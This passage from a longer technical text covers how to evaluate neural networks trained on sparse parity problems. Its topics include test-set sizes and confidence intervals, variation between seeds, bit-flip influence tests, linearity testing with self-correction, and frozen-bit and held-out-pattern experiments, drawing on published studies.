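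A test at ρ = 0 would still have been worth adding, because a high error there would reveal mistakes on inputs whose relevant bits are all equal. A uniform sample would almost never contain such inputs. A low error would prove little, since a predictor that always gives the same answer would also achieve it.

Two values might not be enough for a different kind of parameter. Suppose that all 64 relevant bits start out equal and each one is then replaced, with probability ρ, by a fair coin toss. The inputs at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 are the same as before. At ρ = 0.5, however, about 16 of the relevant bits usually differ from the other 48, which is rare at either end. A predictor that is wrong whenever the smaller group has 10 to 20 bits, and right otherwise, would have an error of zero at ρ = 0, about 0.4% at ρ = 1 and about 87% at ρ = 0.5. A tester should therefore check how the program generates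 each input before dropping the intermediate tests.

### How many test inputs

A predictor with error rate e makes no mistakes on n independent test inputs with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest error rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect score is therefore

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 8,192 inputs this gives the limit of 0.037% mentioned earlier. To show that an error is below 0.01%, a tester needs a perfect score on about 30,000 inputs, and 0.001% takes about 300,000. When there are some mistakes, the result has an interval around it:

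| Mistakes in 8,192 inputs | Measured error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.037% (one-sided) |
| 2 | 0.024% | 0.003% to 0.088% |
| 82 | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 246 | 3.0% | 2.6% to 3.4% |
| 4,096 | 50% | 48.9% to 51.1% |

This is precise enough for almost every cell of the invented grid, but not for the one with an error of 0.02%. With 8,192 inputs, an error of exactly 0.02% is impossible, because one mistake gives 0.012% and two give 0.024%. To measure a 0.02% error with a standard error one tenth that size, the tester needs about 100 mistakes, which takes about 500,000 inputs.

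For parity, inputs and labels are easy to generate, and running the network on half a million inputs takes under 1% of the computation of a training run with a million batches of 64, so there is little reason to keep the test small. When people have to label the inputs, the tester can reduce the labeling by starting with cells where a rough estimate is enough. For example, about a hundred uniform inputs can distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 50%.

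### How much seeds differ

Using more test inputs gives a more precise estimate of one predictor's error, but it doesn't measure how much the error would differ with another seed. That difference can be very large for inputs unlike the training data.

In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (OOD means "out-of-distribution"), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) studied this with strings of brackets. They trained models only on strings that two rules label the same way. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one, so "(())" is valid and "))((" is not. The 270 transformers they trained generalised in many different ways, depending on the settings and the seed. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, consistently learned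 the nesting rule.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, describe the experiment in more detail. They combined three depths, two numbers of attention heads and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For each of the 18 combinations they used five seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the data. All 270 transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings like those in training. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, and scored the answers by the nesting rule:

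- 66 models had an accuracy of exactly 0%, so they followed the counting rule on every string.
- 28 models had an accuracy of at least 90%, and only three of them reached 100%.
- 18 models judged these strings by their first bracket alone, which gave an accuracy of about 55%.

The settings explain part of this variety. For example, no one-layer model learned the nesting rule. But even with identical settings, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data often changed the accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over ninety. Both kinds of randomness mattered about equally. With 1,000 test strings, sampling error is at most about 1.6 points, which is too small to explain these differences.

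The two papers share some authors and probably the same 270 models, so the later one is not an independent replication. It adds a second task, turning English statements into questions, on which 79 models also split into two groups, one for each of two possible rules. Other experiments support the finding. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), some transformers added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but results varied widely between seeds. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), image models judged whether two shapes were the same. All runs of a model started from the same pretrained weights, so only the order of the data differed. In the two configurations that generalised best, most of the five seeds did well on all three sets of unfamiliar images, but one or two did much worse on all three.

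The spread between seeds also tends to grow as the test data moves away from the training data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measures this spread in speech recognition as the standard deviation between seeds divided by the average error rate. It was 1.1% on easy recordings like those in training, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on recordings from a different collection. The researchers attribute most of the last increase to the change of source rather than to difficulty. A train–test grid is likely to show the same pattern. Seeds should agree on common inputs from B, because training on B determines the answers there, but the answers on U depend much more on chance.

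### Reporting and comparing seeds

An average can hide this variation. In the invented grid, the uniform error of 3% at α = 0.5 could be the average of five seeds with errors of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 14.4%, none of which is close to 3%. The median, 0.2%, would give no sign of the seed with the 14.4% error.

The 50% error on B at α = 1 could also be an average over seeds. Inputs from B are all very similar, so a network that has learned nothing will probably give most of them the same answer. Its error on B is the 32% calculated earlier if that answer is +1, and about 68% if it is −1. If half the seeds gave each answer, the average would be 50%, although no single network would have an error near that.

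Failed runs also belong in the report. One plot by Medvedev and colleagues shows how many examples were needed to learn a 5-bit parity, but includes only the runs that succeeded within a million steps. Wherever some runs failed, such a plot makes learning look easier than it was. In another of their experiments, with a deeper network and a different rule, some seeds trained on uniform inputs learned faster with noisy labels than others did with clean ones, so a tester who ran one seed per condition could have concluded that noise helps.

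The variation between seeds is also the baseline for comparing two rows. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that comparing one run of each training method assumes that repeating a run would give the same score. When the researchers repeated their own training with different seeds, the variation was about twice the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. A difference between two training weights therefore means little unless it exceeds the difference between two seeds at the same weight.

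Both parity studies used five seeds, which is enough to show a large and consistent effect but not to rule out occasional failures. The formula for a perfect test score applies here too, with runs in place of inputs. If all five runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Ten runs without a failure lower that limit to 26%, fifteen lower it to 18%, and 59 are needed to bring it below 5%.

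A developer who needs only one good predictor could train several seeds and keep the best. Whether that seed stays better on new inputs depends on what the test measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on another, with a correlation of 3.1%. The 2026 paper itself measures the share of inputs for which one can prove that small changes will not alter the answer, and it found correlations between test sets of 96.3% and 45.5%. If the seeds of a grid row fall into two clearly separate groups on U, picking one from the better group should work. The developer should choose it on validation inputs and then measure its error on fresh ones. That error describes the chosen predictor, not the training weight that produced it.

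## Finding out what rule the predictor follows

Two predictors can have 50% error on uniform inputs even though one has learned nothing and the other computes the parity of 24 of the 25 relevant bits. To tell them apart, a tester has to look at which inputs each predictor gets wrong and how its answers change when the inputs change. The tester needs only the frozen predictor and the freedom to choose its inputs. Some of the tests don't need labels.

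### Errors by number of −1s

The pattern of the error rates eₘ defined earlier, one for each number of −1s, depends on the kind of mistake the predictor makes. The table shows five cases for the running example, which has 50 bits, 25 of them relevant.

| Predictor | 2 −1s | 5 −1s | 10 −1s | 25 −1s | 40 −1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True parity with scattered mistakes on 2% of inputs | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
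| Five-minus predictor | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores one relevant bit | 4% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Uses one extra bit | 4% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Uses one irrelevant bit in place of a relevant one | 8% | 18% | 33% | 51% | 33% |

If the predictor's mistakes are scattered, the error rate stays flat across counts. At a true rate of 2%, 1,000 inputs per count would give about 20 mistakes at each count, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 35 at any of them. If the rule fails beyond some boundary, the error rate jumps there, as in the second row, and then stays near 50% because the predictor's answers are unrelated to the labels.

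In a trained network the error may rise more gradually, but the tester can still see where the rise begins. Breaking the error down by the number of −1s would test Cornacchia and Mossel's explanation for their networks trained on biased inputs. Their 100-bit training inputs contained two or three −1s on average, so if the explanation is right, the error should be near zero at those counts and climb towards 50% as the count approaches fifty.

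The third row has a steady slope because a predictor that ignores one relevant bit is wrong exactly when that bit is −1, which happens in a share m/50 of inputs with m −1s. A predictor that uses one extra bit is wrong exactly when the extra bit is −1, so its error is also m/50. Both predictors have an error of 2% on B and 50% on U. The tester has to change bits individually to find out which one causes the errors.

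### Flipping one bit at a time

The bit-flip test works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from U and record the predictor's answers.
2. Flip the first bit in every input, leave the other bits alone, and run the predictor again.
3. Calculate the share of answers that changed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other bits.

With 50 bits this takes 51,000 predictions and no labels. The share for each bit is an estimate of its influence on the predictor, just as the influence defined earlier measures a bit's effect on the true rule. (Influence can also forecast the error when training has withheld one of a bit's two values.)

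| Predictor | Answers changed by flipping a relevant bit | Answers changed by flipping an irrelevant bit | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parity | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores one relevant bit | 0% for that bit, 100% for the other 24 | 0% | 50% |
| Uses one extra bit | 100% | 100% for that bit, 0% for the other 24 | 50% |
| True parity with scattered mistakes on 1% of inputs | 98% | 2% | 1% |
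| Majority vote of the relevant bits | 16% | 0% | 42% |
| Five-minus predictor | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The second and third predictors are no better than guessing on U, but the test shows that each is one bit away from the true rule and identifies that bit. The majority vote uses the right bits but combines them in the wrong way. One vote changes the result of a majority only if the others split evenly (O'Donnell, 2012, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*). For 25 votes, this happens on about 16% of uniform inputs.

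On uniform inputs, the five-minus predictor almost always answers +1, so flipping a bit rarely changes its answer. But on inputs from B, flipping a relevant bit changes about 99.8% of its answers, and flipping an irrelevant bit changes about 0.1%. A tester who used only uniform inputs would wrongly conclude that the predictor had not found the relevant bits.

If the pattern of the true parity held on every input, the predictor would have to compute the parity of S or its exact opposite, because flipping bits one at a time leads from any input to any other. One labelled example would settle which. The test only samples inputs, but an approximate version of the argument still holds. Count it as an exception when flipping a relevant bit leaves the answer unchanged or flipping an irrelevant bit changes it, and let E be the sum of the exception rates of all the bits. If P is the predictor's uniform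 error, a standard result called the Poincaré inequality gives

4P(1 − P) ≤ E

If the exception rate is 0.1% for each of the 50 bits, E is 5%, so P is either below 1.3% or above 98.7%. The bound is often loose. For example, mistakes scattered over 1% of inputs produce an exception rate of about 2% per bit, so E is 99% and almost every value of P remains possible.

### The Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test

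A different test checks whether the predictor is close to any parity. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) introduced it in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that they aimed to test a program that is supposed to compute a given function and, if it passes, to correct its remaining mistakes.

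Write f(x) for the predictor's answer on input x. One check has three steps:

1. Draw two inputs, x and y, independently from U.
2. Multiply them bit by bit to get a third input, x·y.
3. Check that f(x)f(y) = f(x·y).

Every parity passes every check, since each relevant bit of x·y is the product of the corresponding bits of x and y. For example, under the earlier parity of bits 1, 2 and 4, the inputs (+1, −1, −1, +1) and (−1, −1, +1, −1) both have the label −1. Their product is (−1, +1, −1, −1), whose label is +1, the product of the two labels.

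The converse is more useful: if the check fails with probability at most ε, then f differs from some parity on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. Blum and colleagues used majority votes to prove a version of this with a less precise constant, and *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) translates their argument into a formal logical system.

If 300 checks all pass, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Each check uses three predictions, so 900 predictions are enough to show that the predictor is within 1% of some parity. According to *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024), no method can do fundamentally better, because any test needs on the order of 1/ε predictions to show that a predictor is within ε of a parity. A check that multiplies more than two random inputs catches mistakes more often but uses more predictions, so the total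 stays about the same.

### Why the test works

O'Donnell gives a short proof, which he credits to Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, whose paper is *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*. It measures how strongly the predictor correlates with each possible parity. For a set T of bits, let c(T) be the average, over uniform inputs, of f(x) times the parity of T. The product is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they don't, so

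c(T) = 1 − 2 · (share of inputs on which f differs from the parity of T)

There are 2ᵈ sets T and therefore 2ᵈ parities, counting the parity of the empty set, which is always +1. Because different parities are uncorrelated under U, every function f of d bits is a unique weighted sum of them, with the numbers c(T) as the weights. This sum is called the Fourier expansion of f. The proof has three steps.

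First, the squares of all the c(T) add up to 1. Since f(x) is always +1 or −1, the average of f(x)² is 1. When we multiply out the squared expansion, every product of two different parities averages to zero, so only the sum of the c(T)² remains.

Next, consider f(x)f(y)f(x·y), which is +1 when a check passes and −1 when it fails. Its average is 1 minus twice the failure rate. Replacing each factor by its expansion gives terms with one parity of x, one of y and one of x·y. The parity of x·y splits into a parity of x times a parity of y, so a term averages zero unless all three sets are the same. What remains is

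1 − 2 · (failure rate) = sum of c(T)³ over all T

Finally, each cube c(T)³ is at most c(T)² times the largest c. Since the squares add up to 1, the sum of the cubes is at most the largest c. If the failure rate is ε, some parity therefore has c(T) of at least 1 − 2ε, so f differs from that parity on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

The bound is usually pessimistic by a factor of about three. A true parity with scattered mistakes on 1% of inputs fails about 3% of the checks, because each check uses three answers and a mistake in any one of them makes it fail. At the other extreme, the majority vote of 25 bits fails about 45% of checks, close to the 50% failure rate of random answers.

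### Correcting individual answers

A predictor close to a parity may still be wrong on the input that a user cares about. If we could only ask for its answer on that input, repeating the question would not help, because a fixed predictor makes the same mistake each time. Self-correction avoids the problem by asking about random inputs instead. To find the parity's value on x, draw r from U and output

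f(x·r)f(r)

The output is right if both answers agree with the parity, because every bit of r appears twice in the product and cancels. For every x, r and x·r are each uniform, so each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The output is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, even when f itself is wrong on x.

With ε = 1%, a single random r gives the right value at least 98% of the time. Drawing several values of r and taking a majority vote reduces the remaining error quickly:

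| Random draws | Predictions needed | Chance of a wrong result, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.12% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.008% |
| 11 | 22 | 0.000003% |

Self-correction can turn a predictor that is useless on B into a very good one. The earlier predictor that is wrong on exactly the inputs with five or fewer −1s has a uniform error of two in a billion but fails on 99.95% of inputs from B. With self-correction, the probability that a single draw gives the wrong answer on any given one of those inputs is at most about four in a billion.

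Self-correction can also make a good predictor worse. The five-minus predictor is right on almost all inputs from B, but on U it almost always outputs +1, which is the parity of the empty set. Self-correction therefore returns +1 on almost every draw, and the error on B rises from 0.024% to 32%, the same as always guessing +1.

### Which parity the predictor follows

A predictor can pass the test without following the right rule. The five-minus predictor passes almost every check, and so does a predictor that always answers +1. Predictors that ignore a relevant bit or use an extra one pass every check, because each computes a parity exactly. As O'Donnell points out, the test shows that the function is close to one of the 2ᵈ parities without identifying which.

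The bit-flip test can identify which bits the parity uses. On the input in which only bit i is −1, the correct parity value is −1 if the parity uses bit i and +1 if it does not. Multiplying this input by r flips bit i of r, so self-correction on this input compares the predictor's answers before and after the flip. If f is within 1% of a parity, flipping a bit that the parity uses changes at least 98% of answers, and flipping any other bit changes at most 2%. Five random draws per bit, or 500 predictions in all, identify every bit the parity uses with a chance of error below 0.4%.

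A researcher who knows S can compare it with this set. Anyone else needs labelled examples, but twenty uniform inputs are enough. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all uniform inputs, so a predictor within 1% of some parity has a uniform error of either at most 1% or at least 49%. On twenty inputs, a predictor that follows the true parity will almost never make more than three mistakes, while one that follows a wrong parity has about a one in 600 chance of making three or fewer. The examples should come from U, because if they came from B, a predictor that ignores one relevant bit would label all twenty correctly about two thirds of the time.

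Sometimes a tester has only a record of a predictor's past answers and cannot choose new inputs. Arora and colleagues describe a method for this case that needs on the order of d + 1/ε answers on uniform inputs. The tester finds a parity that fits about d of the answers, for example by Gaussian elimination, and then checks it against the rest. The method works well when the predictor is an exact parity, but it is sensitive to mistakes. If the predictor is wrong on 1% of inputs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 answers is wrong, and then the equations lead to the wrong parity.

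### Checking for a parity on biased inputs

The Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test is for uniform inputs. Drawing x and y from B instead does not adapt it properly, because each bit of their product is −1 with probability 3.9% instead of 2%, so the third input comes from a different distribution. Khot and Mittal (2025) discuss a better version, which uses four inputs, in *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime*. For the running example, the tester could fill in each bit position separately. With probability 96%, it sets that bit to +1 in all four inputs. Otherwise, it randomly picks one of the eight patterns with an even number of −1s. Each input on its own then follows B, and the product of a parity's four answers is always +1.

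This test is reliable when nearly all checks pass, although the exact opposite of a parity passes too. A pass rate only slightly above one half is much harder to interpret. Khot and Mittal prove that if bits are −1 with probability q below one half, a check of this type needs at least 1 + 1/q answers to show that the function correlates with some parity. With fewer, some functions pass noticeably more often than chance despite having almost no correlation with any parity. The minimum for B is 51 answers per check, whereas three are enough under U.

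The five-minus predictor passes nearly all checks on both distributions because it is close to the true parity on B and close to a constant on U. If the bit-flip test finds different sets on the two distributions, the predictor does not follow a single parity everywhere, and the breakdown by number of −1s shows where its rule changes.

### Three causes of a high uniform error

A trained network can fail on uniform inputs because training had not converged, the network did not find the relevant bits, or it found them but combined them wrongly. The tester should check for convergence first, since more training might change the function that the other tests examine.

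For a fixed training set, the tester can again compare the accuracy on training examples with the accuracy on fresh ones. Paren reports both for the small transformer trained on uniform inputs:

| Input bits | Training examples | Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 18 | 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 18 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |
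| 22 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 82.2% | 50.6% |
| 22 | 240,000 | 300,000 | 77.1% | 70.2% |

In the first row, the network had fitted its training set but learned very little that applied to other inputs, so more steps on the same data would probably not have helped. The next two rows show the case mentioned earlier, in which training for longer solved the problem. In the last two rows, the network with more data was less accurate on its training examples but much better on fresh ones, which shows why training accuracy is hard to judge alone. These figures are averages over at least five seeds, so a test accuracy of 70.2% could also mean that the network learned the rule with some seeds but not with others.

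Training for longer is the most direct check, but a network can make progress while its error curve stays flat, as Barak and colleagues found for sparse parities. A tester can look for this progress by running the bit-flip test on saved checkpoints and measuring how much the network's raw output changes, before rounding to +1 or −1. If the effect of flipping relevant bits grows over training relative to that of flipping irrelevant ones, the network may still be learning the rule.

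Once training has converged, the bit-flip test shows whether the network found the relevant bits. If it did not, flipping a relevant bit changes the answers about as often as flipping an irrelevant one. A network that has memorised its training set might change about half its answers for every bit, while a constant predictor changes none. Because of predictors like the five-minus one, the tester should run the test on B as well as U before concluding that the network chose the wrong bits.

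If the network's output depends on the relevant bits and not on the irrelevant ones, but the uniform error is high, the network has probably combined the right bits wrongly. The tester can confirm this by giving the irrelevant bits random values and checking the network's answers at each count of −1s among the relevant bits. The correct answer alternates between +1 and −1 as this count goes from 0 to 25. A network might alternate correctly up to a count of four and then always answer +1. Counting the −1s among all the bits would make this change harder to see, because an input with ten −1s can have anywhere from zero to ten of them in relevant positions.

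The tester can also freeze the network's first layer and retrain the remaining layers on labelled uniform inputs. If the error falls quickly, the first layer already held useful information about the relevant bits. The tester should repeat this with a random first layer, in case the later layers could have learned the rule without help. Cornacchia and Mossel ran a similar two-stage experiment, but they kept training the whole network. The network learned quickly on uniform inputs, which suggests that biased training had found the relevant bits but not how to combine them.

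### Learning a correct truth table from bit influences

Ghoukasian and Kratsios use influences to build a predictor rather than to test one. Their algorithm, Macchiato, learns a logical formula from uniform labelled inputs in several stages:

1. Estimate how strongly each bit influences whether the current predictor is wrong. The first predictor gives the same answer to every input.
2. Select up to K of the most influential bits.
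3. Group the training examples by the values of these bits, and record in each group whether the predictor is mostly right or mostly wrong.
4. Use a program called Espresso to turn this table into a short logical formula.
5. Reverse the predictor's answer wherever the formula indicates a mistake, then start again with the mistakes that remain.

A second algorithm converts the finished formula into a ReLU network that gives the same answers on all inputs of +1s and −1s. Anyone can therefore learn the network's rule by reading the formula, although the network's answers may no longer match the formula's after further training.

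They prove that if the mistakes at every stage depend on at most s of the d bits, then with high probability

uniform error ≤ C · √( t · (2ˢ + s · ln(e·d/s) + ln(t/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of training examples, t is the maximum number of stages, δ is a small chance of failure, and C is a constant that they do not specify. The guarantee depends on several further assumptions:

- The influence estimates are accurate at every stage.
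- The bits that matter at each stage have influences clearly above the selection threshold. If there are more than K such bits, a clear gap must separate the ones the algorithm selects from the rest.
- The mistakes at each stage depend only on the selected bits.
- Each stage uses a fresh batch of examples. The practical version of the algorithm reuses the same ones.

For parity, these assumptions can hold only if K is at least the number of relevant bits. The separation is then perfect, since relevant bits have influence 1 and the others 0. If K is smaller, all the relevant bits tie for selection, and any incomplete set of them gives no information about the label. The 25-bit parity would need K to be at least 25, which makes 2ˢ about 34 million. Even if C were 1 and there were only one stage, getting the bound below 50% would take more than 130 million examples. The guarantee is therefore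 useful mainly for rules with very few relevant bits.

Estimating the influences is also difficult. Someone testing a predictor can flip any bit and get a new prediction, but Macchiato has only its training labels, so it relies on pairs of training inputs that differ in a single bit. Such pairs are rare when inputs are long. For example, 64 million uniform inputs of 50 bits contain only about two pairs for each bit. Ghoukasian and Kratsios also give a guarantee for accurate influence estimates, but it assumes that the learner receives such pairs directly.

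In their experiments they used ordinary training data and random rules on a few relevant bits. The table shows four of the cases with eight relevant bits, along with the expected number of pairs for each bit:

| Input bits | Training examples | Bits selected per stage (K) | Expected pairs per bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 15 | 99.3% |
| 15 | 4,000 | 6 | 244 | 83.8% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 6 | 8 | 76.3% |
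| 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 1 | 60.7% |

In the first case, K was large enough to cover the whole rule, and 15 pairs per bit were plenty to tell relevant bits from irrelevant ones. A conventionally trained ReLU network of similar size reached only 72.7% on the same data. The second case had many more pairs, but each stage could use only six of the eight relevant bits. The last case had the same limit and about one pair per bit, so the influence estimates were very poor. Running Espresso once on all 23 bits gave 100% accuracy, so the training data still contained enough information, but this run took almost ten minutes instead of about one second.

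## Held-out patterns, longer inputs and reversed correlations

A tester who suspects a particular wrong rule can leave one kind of input out of training, or tie an irrelevant feature to the label, and then test on inputs where the suspected rule and the true rule disagree. This is an alternative to mixing uniform inputs into the training data. If the training data still determine the correct answers for the test inputs, a failure means that training did not use that evidence. If several rules fit the training data equally well, the test shows which one the network learned.

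### Freezing one bit

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) studied the simplest design of this kind in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*. One bit is +1 in every training input, and the other bits are uniform. All the bits are uniform in testing.

Suppose the true rule is the parity of 25 out of 50 bits, and the tester freezes one of the 25 at +1 in the training data. The product of the other 24 relevant bits then fits the training data perfectly. A predictor that computes this product ignores a relevant bit, so its uniform error is 50%, as shown earlier. The tester should report the error separately for each value of the frozen bit to distinguish this predictor, which has errors of 0% and 100%, from a network that guesses, which has an error of about 50% on both.

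No learning method could do better by examining the data more carefully. In Gaussian elimination, the frozen bit is always recoded as 0, so the unknown for whether that bit is relevant appears in no equation.

### The influence lemma

Abbe and colleagues connect the damage from freezing a bit to that bit's influence, the chance that flipping it changes the label. Their lemma assumes that the network learns the true rule with the frozen bit permanently set to +1. Then

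½ · average of (label − prediction)² = influence of the frozen bit

The bit is −1 in half of the test inputs. On those inputs, the prediction is wrong exactly when flipping the bit changes the label. Each mistake has a squared difference of 4, because one of the two values is +1 and the other is −1. The left side is therefore ½ · ½ · 4 · influence, which equals the influence.

The loss in the lemma is twice the error rate. For a relevant bit of a parity, the influence and the loss are both 1, so the error rate is 50%. For an irrelevant bit, all three are zero.

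Abbe and colleagues work through a rule in which the first of four bits selects which pair of bits to multiply:

label = x₂x₃ if x₁ = +1
label = x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1

Suppose x₂ is frozen. Flipping it changes the label only when x₁ is +1, so its influence is ½. The predicted function returns x₃ when x₁ is +1 and x₃x₄ otherwise. It is wrong on the quarter of all inputs where x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1.

The training data include every combination of x₃ and x₄, so a network could learn to multiply two neighbouring bits and apply the same operation to x₂ and x₃. Abbe and colleagues point out that the true rule has a shorter description than the predicted one, which multiplies in one case and copies a bit in the other. A learner biased towards short descriptions might therefore recover the true rule, but they leave this idea for future work.

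They also consider a function that outputs zero whenever x₂ is −1. Its loss is ¼, half that of the predicted function. But if the tester needs an answer of +1 or −1, replacing each zero with a coin toss gives an error rate of 25%, the same as the predicted function's.

Abbe and colleagues prove that linear regression models trained by gradient descent behave as the lemma assumes. In experiments, multilayer networks and transformers closely matched its prediction. The frozen-bit test therefore works well for detecting a network that ignores whatever never varied in training. It can't detect mistakes unrelated to the frozen bit, and checking all 50 bits this way takes 50 training runs.

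### The preference for low degree

The lemma's assumption is a special case of a broader tendency. A function's degree is the number of bits in the largest parity that has a nonzero weight in its Fourier expansion. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, argue that when several functions fit the training data, some networks learn the one of lowest degree. The paper breaks ties by choosing the function with the smallest sum of squared weights on parities of the largest size, then on the next largest, and so on, which leaves exactly one function.

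Two bits are enough to show what this means. Let the true rule be x₁x₂, and let x₂ be +1 throughout training. Four rules with answers of +1 or −1 fit the two training inputs:

| Rule | (+1, +1), seen | (−1, +1), seen | (+1, −1), unseen | (−1, −1), unseen | Squared weight on x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ (true rule) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| (1 + x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂)/2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | ¼ |
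| (−1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | ¼ |

The lowest-degree rule is x₁, which is wrong on both unseen inputs. The true rule has the most weight on the two-bit product, so a network biased toward low-degree rules is least likely to learn it.

Now suppose training includes every input except (−1, −1). The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits the three training labels and has degree 1. On the missing input it gives −3, which rounds to −1, but the correct label is +1. The same happens with more bits. If training omits one of the eight inputs of a three-bit parity, the lowest-degree function that fits the other seven gives −7 times the correct label on the missing input.

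The preference can also produce something very close to the five-minus predictor. Suppose a network in the running example trains on all inputs with at most five −1s and on nothing else. There is exactly one function of degree five or less that fits these data. If m of the relevant bits are −1, its output is

1 − 2m + 4·C(m, 2) − 8·C(m, 3) + 16·C(m, 4) − 32·C(m, 5)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m bits. For m up to 5, this gives the correct label. It gives −63 for six −1s, −321 for seven and −1,023 for eight, and it stays negative for every larger count. After rounding, the predictor is right up to five relevant −1s and answers −1 to everything beyond that, so its uniform error is about 50%. Abbe and colleagues use the preference for low degree to explain failures of this kind, in which training limits the number of −1s.

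How closely networks follow the preference for the lowest-degree function depends on their design and learning rate. Abbe and colleagues prove the preference for networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, when the rule depends on few bits, and for diagonal linear networks, a simplified type, when the rule is linear. Transformers showed the same tendency in experiments. With very large learning rates or mean-field scaling, the preference was "leaky", meaning that the learned function put more weight on larger parities than the lowest-degree function does.

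A network's architecture can also supply the missing information. The parity of all the input bits doesn't depend on their order. A network built to ignore order must give the same answer to (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so its output depends only on the number of −1s. With one bit frozen at +1, the training data can still include every possible count except the one where all the bits are −1. Passing the frozen-bit test may therefore depend more on how a developer built the network than on what it learned from the data.

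### Withholding a whole pattern

A tester can also withhold the answer for one complete pattern while leaving indirect evidence of it in the data. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) does this with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that are repeatedly updated based on their own values and their neighbours' values. In the main experiment, each cell's new value is the XOR of its current value and those of its two neighbours. XOR is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so the rule is a three-bit parity written with 0 and 1.

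Three bits have eight possible patterns. Gray chose one, such as 101, and removed the training loss wherever that pattern occurred, so the network never received a direct correction for it. The network could learn about the pattern only from later steps, because it had to predict four successive rows, using its predictions for each row as the input for the next. If it gave the wrong value for 101 in the first predicted row, that error spoiled its predictions for nearby cells in the second row, and training corrected some of those.

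The design rules out one explanation for success. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the patterns most similar to the missing one have the opposite label:

| Bits that differ from the missing pattern | Number of patterns | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Opposite |
| 2 | 3 | Same |
| 3 | 1 | Opposite |

A nearest-neighbour method predicts the majority label among the most similar training examples. With one or three neighbours, all the votes are for the wrong label. With five the vote is three to two against the right answer, and with all seven it is four to three. If each pattern's vote has a weight w that never increases with distance, the total in favour of the right label is

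−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃

This can't be positive, because w₁ is at least as large as w₂. Gray proves similar results for decision trees and for kernel methods, which weight examples by a smooth measure of similarity. If the weight is r to the power of the distance, with r between 0 and 1, the total for a parity of n bits is (1 − r)ⁿ − 1, which is negative.

The proof for arbitrary decreasing weights holds for three bits but not for four. A missing four-bit pattern has four neighbours at distance one and six at distance two, so a vote among the nearest nine favours the right label five to four. Anyone adapting the design to longer patterns should check which similarity methods it still rules out.

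### How often the transformers succeeded

Gray trained two-layer transformers on rows of 101 cells, using ten seeds for each hidden pattern. The table also includes Rule D, which combines five cells using XOR, OR and AND. For the XOR rule, a run counted as successful if it reached at least 70% accuracy on the hidden pattern.

| Rule and training method | Patterns hidden | Mean accuracy on hidden patterns | Successful runs |
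|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, 50 epochs, all eight patterns in turn | 1 of 8 | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
| XOR, 220 epochs, six patterns that had failed | 1 of 8 | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D, standard method | 8 of 32 | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D, predictions rounded before reuse | 8 of 32 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D, only one step predicted | 8 of 32 | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Rule D, patterns hidden only in the first step | 8 of 32 | 99.3% | 10 of 10 |

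Four patterns succeeded with all ten seeds, but 000 succeeded with only three and 111 with only four. Gray did not repeat the other two patterns with longer training, so the success rate of 47 out of 60 covers only six of the eight.

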